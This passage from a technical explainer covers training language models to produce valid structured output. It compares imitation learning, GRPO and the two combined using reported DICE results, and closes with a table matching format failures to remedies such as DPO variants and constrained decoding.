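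GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If all attempts in a group have the right format, they receive the same format bonus and the subtraction cancels it, so the format reward fades by itself as the model learns the format. The format reward also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group has the wrong format. If a model writes valid output 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 attempts.

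*DICE* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrites a larger model's free-text answers in a strict XML template. Its reward is one point for the right format and one for the right answer. The table compares three ways to train it, each for three passes through the data. The last column shows how often twenty independent outputs on MATH would all be valid.

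| Training | MATH: valid format / right answer | CommonsenseQA: valid format / right answer | Twenty valid outputs, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 98.4% / 75.6% | 100% / 82.8% | 72% |
| GRPO | 92.0% / 73.2% | 89.2% / 77.2% | 19% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 99.8% / 78.8% | 100% / 85.6% | 96% |

Li, Liao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is inefficient at teaching a format from scratch. It did greatly increase the share of valid outputs, though. When the untrained small model had to solve MATH problems by itself, with two examples of the format in its prompt, only 1.0% of its outputs were valid. Solving a problem is harder than rewriting an answer, so the true starting point may have been higher. Even so, 92% valid outputs is too low for an agent that needs many valid actions in a row, and GRPO also needs more compute per pass because the model has to write 16 outputs for every example.

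Combining imitation with GRPO works best, possibly because imitation brings the model close to the template and the GRPO reward then corrects the remaining errors. A typical MATH output has 25 format tokens and 135 reasoning tokens for every answer token, so most of the imitation loss comes from reasoning tokens, whereas the reward depends only on the format and the answer.

Research on agents offers similar evidence. *Customer-Agent* (2026) reports that exploration is often impractical when a model with no experience of tools has to discover well-formed code by trial and error. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of agents that use chemistry tools, reports that a short imitation warm-up helped at least as much as reinforcement learning alone.

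### Which remedy fits which failure

The remedies act on different failures, so an engineer needs to know which one is occurring before choosing.

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes format errors that the pairs do not contrast | Format-only pairs with a masked loss | Little evidence for a format the model has never used |
| The whole preferred output becomes less likely | DPO-Positive or Bounded DPO | Single format tokens can still lose probability |
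| Uncertain preferred tokens become less likely | TAB-PO's barrier | Small losses above the threshold, and errors in the preferred output |
| The harness cannot parse an action | Constrained decoding | Wrong but valid actions, and reasoning that never ends |
| The model's own new errors are missing from the recorded pairs | Format reward in online training | Slow learning if valid output is rare at the start |
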